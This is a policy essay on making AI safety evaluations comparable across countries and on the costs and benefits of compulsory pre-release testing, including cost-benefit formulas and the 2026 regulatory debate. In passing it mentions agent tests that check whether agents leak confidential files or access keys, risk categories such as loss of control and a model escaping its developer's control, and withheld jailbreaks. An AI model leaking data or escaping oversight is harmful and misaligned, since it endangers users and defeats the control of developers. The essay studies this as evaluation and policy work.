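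Baek and colleagues do not identify the cause. In Singapore the simulated customer and the agent took turns, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask a question. The institutes also limited the length of a run in different ways. Singapore left 17 runs of Korea's scenarios out of its percentages because they hit its limit, while none of Korea's runs did. Counting those runs as failures would lower Singapore's figure for Model B on those scenarios from 36.4 to 33.3, closer to Korea's 31.7.

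The two institutes solved some problems from the earlier exercise. They scored safety separately from success, so that an agent would not fail a safety test just because its tools broke. An agent that never opens a confidential file cannot leak it, so they marked such cases "not applicable" instead of counting them as safe, and published how often this happened. In Korea's runs of its own scenarios, the label covered 19.1 per cent of the safety checks on Model C. The institutes also gave the AI judge narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an access key. In a sample of runs, human reviewers agreed with the judge on 99.3 per cent of the checks in Singapore and 95.6 per cent in Korea. This material was easier than the fraud tests in nine languages, but the figures suggest that precise questions make automatic grading much easier to compare.

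### Reporting enough for others to adjust

When laboratories use different methods, readers can still compare their results if they know what those methods were. In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agreed, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should

- decide what they want to find out before they start;
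- explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the test;
- choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is the model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- estimate the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
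- consider different languages and cultures.

These are sensible, but none sets a number. The two laboratories in the opening example could follow all eight and still report 20 and 89 per cent, though a reader would be able to see why.

The network left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that three members had published on these questions by the network's July meeting in Seoul. France's institute advised evaluators to begin with the decision that a test will inform and to run cheap tests first. Canada's institute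 argued for being open about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as biology questions and working jailbreaks. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

A report template would do the most to make test results comparable, but none of the three papers was about one. If a laboratory does not record its token budget when it runs a test, nobody can reliably work it out months later. A short compulsory form listing the settings in the table above, with room for notes, would still leave laboratories free to choose their methods.

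In its July guidance, NAAIMES tells evaluators to mark answers in the same way for every model, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find a model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. To keep this fair, evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. A laboratory that tunes and reports on the same questions will tend to get a higher score, which readers may mistake for a difference between models.

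The split makes the final score less precise, which matters for small tests. With 100 questions, about 25 would remain for the final score, and a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more than the share.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and spontaneous misbehaviour, and trials with people, so it does not settle how to compare most of the evidence governments acted on in 2026. The network plans to cover agents next.

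### Linking different tests

Statisticians can sometimes compare two models that never took the same test, if enough other models took both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

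score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's ability and D the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply the score on that benchmark rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Only the difference between C and D affects the predicted score, so Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0.

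Suppose one model scores 73 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 1, and another scores 27 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 2.2, with α equal to 2 for both. The formula gives abilities of about 1.5 and 1.7, so the second model is more capable. It scored much lower because its benchmark was much harder.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024. The scale also accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues had not used to build it. This agreement is good evidence that the combined score measures something real.

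A linked score still combines many skills into one number. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that required images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had used different prompts, tools and budgets, so linked scores still have the problems that reporting is meant to solve. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

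Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average when there was none. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. The same approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale METR used to estimate Anthropic's speed-up. METR compared growth before and after a chosen month, so the false-alarm rate does not apply directly to its result.

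A general index would be a poor basis for a rule about hacking, because a model could reach the rule's limit by getting better at mathematics. An index made only of hacking tests would need results from several models on most of those tests. CAISI and AISI did a simple version of this when each used its own tests to match GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. Institutes could make this routine by running the same few open-weight models on every new test they write, since every institute can keep an identical copy of those models.

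### The pace of formal standards

Formal standards have more authority than guidance from a network because they go through the expert consensus process that Abdu and Jacobs found missing from most AI evaluations. But the process is slow, typically taking the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) about three years from proposal to published standard. If the length of cyber tasks that models can finish doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time, so a standard that named particular tasks would be out of date by the time it was published.

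ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It contains no test of a model's abilities, so it does not address how to compare test results. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the lack of standards was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The request did not cover frontier models, for which the "standardised protocols" in Article 55 of the AI Act are still mostly missing.

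NIST's answer is its "Zero Draft" project. NIST writes a first draft with comments from anyone interested, then offers it to a standards body as a starting point. This should shorten the early stage, when committees often argue about what to write, but it does not speed up the negotiations and votes that follow. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends building on the project.

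Even guidance that needs no international vote takes time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and the network's July guidance still cited the draft. In August, however, NIST published another draft that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests".

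The standards bodies should focus on what changes slowly, such as definitions, the report form, the treatment of uncertainty and how laboratories count unfinished runs. Institutes could then replace the tasks and raise the token budgets every few months without revising the standard.

### One test or many

A common test lets a developer test once and use the result in many countries. The OECD article notes that this works even where one government requires the test and another leaves it voluntary, because both laws can refer to the same evidence. A common test also makes trends easier to see, since ten institutes using ten different tests would produce ten short series of results.

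But a test that is the same in every country can still be unsuitable for most of them. In one of Korea's scenarios, the agent had to keep customers' resident registration numbers out of messages to business partners. A test for Kenya would need different documents and probably different frauds, and Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own for the network's third joint test. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that a red-teaming challenge with participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries found inadequate protection in languages other than English. The right answer can also depend on local law. In the network's joint test, graders could not agree whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

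Tests of hacking and biology are the easiest to share, since a software flaw or a virus works in much the same way in every country. Tests of privacy, fraud, advice and forbidden content need local tasks, graders and rules about what counts as a failure. Each country can also set its own pass mark. China's pass marks for acceptable answers, for instance, make sense only alongside its list of forbidden content. All of these tests could still use the same report form, method of counting attempts and reference models.

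Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own rules but accept test results from each other's approved laboratories. Going by the Singapore and Korean figures, if both countries required an agent to get at least half of its runs fully right, Model B would pass Singapore's own scenarios when tested in Singapore and fail them when tested in Korea. Its developer would then choose to be tested in Singapore. Before accepting each other's results, the two institutes would have to find the cause of the gap or require models to exceed the pass mark by enough to cover it. They would also need to repeat the comparison with each new kind of agent, because the results for Models A and C gave no sign that Model B's would diverge.

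Computer security offers a precedent. About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, whose members accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Since 2014, members have been required to accept certificates only at the two lowest of its seven levels of scrutiny, except for product types whose requirements they wrote together. Governments tend to rely on their own laboratories, or those of close allies, for the most sensitive products. AI testing may well develop in the same way. Many governments could accept a foreign result on data leakage, while only a few partners test dangerous capabilities together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3.

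## What testing costs innovation and what it gives back

Even a test that every country accepted would take time. While a developer waits for the result, it loses sales and its customers go without the model. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to have a serious defect, how much harm the defect would do, and how much of that harm a review would prevent.

### When a delay is worth it

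Let p be the chance of a serious defect, H the harm it would do after release, e the share of that harm that a review prevents, c the cost of each day's delay and w the number of days. The review is worth its delay if

p·e·H > c·w.

Suppose each day of review costs $10 million, counting both the developer's lost income and the benefits its customers miss. A 30-day review then costs $300 million. If a defect would do $50 billion of damage and the review would prevent half of it, the review breaks even when the probability of a defect is 1.2 per cent. A 90-day review breaks even at 3.6 per cent. If a defect could do only $500 million of damage, the review would save at most $250 million, so a 30-day review would cost more than it saved even if a defect were certain.

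The table shows the break-even chance of a defect, in per cent, for the same daily cost and the same value of e.

| Harm from a serious defect | 3-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 12 | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| $5 billion | 1.2 | 12 | 36 |
| $50 billion | 0.12 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| $500 billion | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A short review will usually prevent less harm than a long one, so the true figures for three days are higher. Officials choosing between 30 and 90 days should compare only the extra days with the extra harm prevented. If p is 5 per cent and H is $50 billion, 60 more days cost $600 million and are worth it only if they prevent another 24 per cent of the harm. In a biology review, using the extra days for a laboratory trial with novices might prevent that much. In a hacking review where the test takes one day, the extra days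 would not, unless defenders spent the remaining weeks repairing software.

With these numbers, tiered rules do better. Suppose half a per cent of new models have a defect that could do $50 billion of damage. Reviewing every model for 30 days would cost $300 million a model and prevent $125 million of expected harm. Now suppose evaluators first test every model for three days and flag a tenth of them, including nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. A flagged model has a 4.5 per cent chance of a defect, which easily justifies a 30-day review. The average delay falls to six days, so testing costs $60 million a model and prevents about $112 million of expected harm.

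Small companies do not automatically belong in the lightest tier. If a start-up's delay costs $100,000 a day, 30 days cost only $3 million, and a review of a model that could do $500 million of damage breaks even at 1.2 per cent. But the start-up must also pay for documents, computing and staff, however short the review is. With these fixed costs as F, the condition becomes

p·e·H > c·w + F.

If the review costs $5 million, the break-even chance rises to 3.2 per cent. The best reason to exempt small companies is that their models usually can't do much harm, but this doesn't hold for a small model that can. A review that would bankrupt the start-up may still benefit society, and in that case the government could pay the $5 million.

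### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p for a model that does not exist yet. The formula is still useful because officials only need to decide whether p is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than estimating p.

A delay often protects people other than those who pay for it. Suppose a developer bears the whole cost of the delay but expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. It would choose a 30-day review only if p were above 12 per cent. When p is between 1.2 and 12 per cent, the review is good for society but bad for the company, so a voluntary system will tend to fail.

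If only careful companies delay their releases, customers may move to a careless rival and total harm may rise. A national law prevents this at home but not abroad. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a 30-day delay equals between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. But the delay reduces the lead only if it also slows research, and a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one.

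Finally, the formula treats each review as a separate decision, so it leaves out the value of what evaluators learn. A review that finds nothing wrong still produces scores and transcripts that can shorten the next one.

### The costs, and how good the evidence is

In 2026, Anthropic's two models were under export restrictions from 12 June to 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days. At the invented figure of $10 million a day, the first delay would have cost $180 million and the second $130 million.

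In November, Anthropic voluntarily moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Business Times reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". A company can choose the least damaging time to delay its own work, so a regulator should not assume that a compulsory six-week delay would do the same amount of harm.

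David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks compulsory tests would create a queue. In August he compared the idea to the DMV, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He added that the federal aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

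Testing could create a queue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An office testing them one at a time, at 30 days each, would have needed four months. But the wait depends on staff and on how much testing each variant needs. In the 1990s, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for deadlines, and the median approval time for standard new drugs roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. The comparison with drugs is loose, because much of the time needed to bring a drug to market is spent on trials in people, whereas evaluators can run many AI tests in days.

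Sacks's strongest argument is about fixed costs. In a November reply to Amodei, he wrote that big companies can absorb them, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that this "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, contrast this argument with safety advocates' long-standing worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

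Evidence from privacy regulation supports Sacks's general point. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors found that the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Because that law applied to developers of every size, the finding is evidence against testing rules without a size threshold, but much weaker evidence against rules that cover only a few giant companies.

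Tests can also expose secrets. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. If handing over the weights added a 0.5 per cent chance of a theft that would do $50 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $250 million, nearly as much as the cost of a 30-day delay. Testing on the developer's own computers avoids the extra copy, though the developer may then see the test questions.

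Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which makes review before release more valuable, but a rule requiring monitoring or recall would amount to a ban. Sacks has called proposed testing standards a "Trojan horse" and predicted that they could begin as voluntary and end up putting open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). The White House framework, however, reportedly exempted open models.

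The power to approve a model can also be abused. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) argues that a government can demand concessions from a company that needs its approval to earn money from a model. Officials might start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why a model's answers contradict federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a registration requirement became a licensing requirement. He wanted the United States to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests, with developers sharing models a few weeks before release.

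China is weaker evidence than it first appears, because its rules covered public opinion early on, whereas officials could not use a law limited to weapons and hacking against political speech unless Congress rewrote it. Loesel's remedy was also soon outdated. He published it in May, about five weeks before a ban on Anthropic's models that needed no vetting law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiation ended both of that summer's restrictions. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making.

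### What testing gives back

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which presents its contributors' views and not the OECD's, makes the broadest claims. It argues that reliable tests would help people trust AI where it deserves trust, and that more organisations would then adopt it and earn a return on it. It also argues that better evidence would help governments decide faster and with more confidence. The reasoning is plausible, since a hospital, for example, can't easily judge a model for itself, but the article provides no measurements of these gains.

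The same article argues that a common test would make it cheaper to sell across borders and easier for new companies to enter the market. If ten countries each required a separate $2 million test, a developer would spend $20 million to sell in all of them. A single shared test at the same price would save $18 million, which would matter far more to a start-up than to Google.

Tests can replace bans, as NIST's did for police face recognition in Virginia. Nobody can know whether an agreed test would have prevented or shortened the ban on Fable and Mythos, but it would have given Anthropic a definite standard to meet.

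A good test result can also exempt a developer from a duty, as the EU's compute rule allows, but regulators should grant the exemption only when testers have tried hard to bring out the model's full capabilities.

Some of the burden that companies blame on regulation may come from not knowing what the rules require. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies and surveys in which unclear parts of the AI Act made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to report hesitation, so surveys probably overstate the effect. Still, a published test with a known pass mark would remove some of the uncertainty about the rules, even if the mark were strict.

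### Designs that lower the cost

A narrow scope keeps most developers out of the system. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes requiring outside testing only for models above a compute threshold, and only for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also limits who must take part, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its evaluations would cover threats to civil liberties and competition as well, giving officials more grounds for holding up a model. Changing the bill's definition of covered systems would require a joint resolution of Congress, which guards against creeping scope but would also make an outdated threshold hard to change.

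A time limit works only if the law states what happens when time runs out. If the developer may then release the model, an agency with too few staff will let dangerous models through. If the model stays blocked, the agency can stop it by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to allow release by default, with a single extension that requires written reasons and a specific test result. This would prevent officials from using an extension simply to catch up on their work.

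A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from a penalty or lawsuit if it meets stated conditions. This protection makes companies more willing to test and report, but a company with full immunity after passing a test would have little financial reason to keep looking for defects. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports and supports Amodei's view that compliance should not replace liability, and that companies should answer for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care.

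A narrower safe harbour can protect the report while leaving the company liable for the harm. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules within ten days generally escape a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. An AI version could bar regulators from fining a company based on its own near-miss reports.

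Regulatory sandboxes let a company try a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator supervises and relaxes some rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016 for financial technology, and more than 70 jurisdictions followed, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the British sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering. Investors apparently valued the regulator's attention, but the increase in funding does not show whether the products were safer.

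The AI Act is the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to others. It avoids fines under another law only if the authority for that law took part in the supervision. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies fear a sandbox would not protect them from penalties under, for example, the medical device rules, and that there are too few success stories to reassure them. A maker of diagnostic software would therefore want its medical regulator involved from the start.

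Regulatory sandboxes suit products that could do only limited harm to a known group of people. They suit frontier models less well, because a single user with a dangerous model could harm people far outside the trial. Technical sandboxes are more useful for these models. They are isolated environments where evaluators measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and security.

Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, lowers the daily cost of a review. If trusted partners can obtain 40 per cent of a model's value during the 30 days, the cost per day falls from $10 million to $6 million and the break-even chance of a defect falls from 1.2 to 0.72 per cent. Partners who use the time to repair their systems also raise e, the share of harm prevented. Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked this way. Staged release also gives early partners an advantage, so the gain depends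 on fair criteria for choosing them.

A sunset date, after which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, addresses the fear that government checkpoints only grow. The federal draft's audit rules, for example, would expire after three years. But the best testers may not join an office that could close, and companies can put off compliance and lobby against renewal. Congress could avoid some of these problems by keeping the testing office permanent and letting the 10^26 threshold expire every two years unless officials showed that it still covered the right models.

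### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the five:

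- developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them;
- government agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out compulsory tests;
- outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's;
- a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models;
- the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

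Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also wants to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block users there from accessing data centres remotely. These measures are meant to protect American companies' lead, which would give them time to be careful.

The waiting period is the newest part of the plan. Amodei compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic's experimental version lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. In the version for Congress, a qualified agency could extend the wait.

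The wait slows research by less than its length, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets them back by

w(1 − 1/k).

If a new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the old one (k = 1.5), a 90-day wait sets research back 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back fewer than five. At k = 10, the 90-day wait sets it back 81 days. Waiting therefore delays research most when each model speeds it up the most, which is also when people have the least time to understand what they have built. The formula assumes that the old model can do the same work more slowly. If a new model could do research that the old one couldn't do at all, the setback would be the full 90 days.

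In the mildest case, with two generations a year, a 90-day wait would still set research back about two months a year. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, a lead of six to 12 months over them could disappear within three to six years, and faster if k grew. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on the export controls, or on China agreeing to something similar.

Some critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, who called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. When k is small, the arithmetic supports his view. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive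 rules.

Thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain companies in practice. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own safety policy separate. A company can therefore satisfy a law with one document while another guides its decisions. This need not be bad faith, since a legal filing and an internal policy have different readers, but the public may get paperwork that changes nothing.

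### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often by keeping competitors out. Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious capture because the largest companies could afford to comply and start-ups could not. The charge also extends beyond Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator for brokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Sacks said the "self" in self-regulation was a fig leaf for a new government agency.

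In August, Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on its content and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The compute threshold in his June proposal supports his claim, since most start-ups and nearly all small custom models would fall below it. Sacks's objection would apply to a law that counted the compute used to train a large open model toward the total of every company that adapts it, so how the law counts compute matters more than either man's slogans.

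A threshold can still protect incumbents. A company that has trained models just below it must take on the whole fixed cost of compliance to grow past it, while Anthropic and Google already have safety teams. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a general slowdown. It had gone public two weeks before the essay, and a law that slowed everyone would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. That interest is a reason to read its bills closely, but it isn't evidence that the dangers are invented.

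Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down. Going by Le Pogam's account, this is a fair criticism of the November essay. Amodei's June proposal did call for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but it didn't specify how to provide it. Court review, published criteria and written reasons would be obvious candidates.

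Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project also warn of regulatory capture, but their concern is almost the reverse of Sacks's. They think nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Both complaints could be true of a law that required expensive documents but never stopped a release.

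| Who | What they want | What they fear most | Where the case is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside tests, power to block, and a wait before new models help build their successors | AI progress that outruns safeguards | It relies on export controls to preserve the American lead |
| Sacks | No approval before release | Queues, fixed costs and rules that favour large companies | A compute threshold would exempt most small developers |
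| Loesel | Voluntary tests at CAISI | Officials who use approval as political leverage | The June ban happened without a vetting law |
| Contributors to *A five-step roadmap* | Better, shared tests | Uncertainty that slows adoption and policy | They offer no measurements of the gains |
| Westover and Sheffield | More than case-by-case regulation | Official approval of dangerous models | They must show that a broader halt could be enforced |

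Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's essays. In October it circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

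The judge protects against the abuse that Loesel fears, but the word "imminent" is the weak point. A judge might well find that a 5 per cent chance of $50 billion in damage is not an imminent threat, even though the expected loss is $2.5 billion and a 30-day review that prevented half of it would be worth four times its cost. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International.

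Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did not attempt the sensible things in Amodei's essay. An Anthropic spokesperson had called the draft's policies "sensible" and in line with the company's own framework. The draft and the essay differ most clearly on state law, which the draft would partly override and the essay would leave mostly alone. To find out which position Anthropic holds, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.
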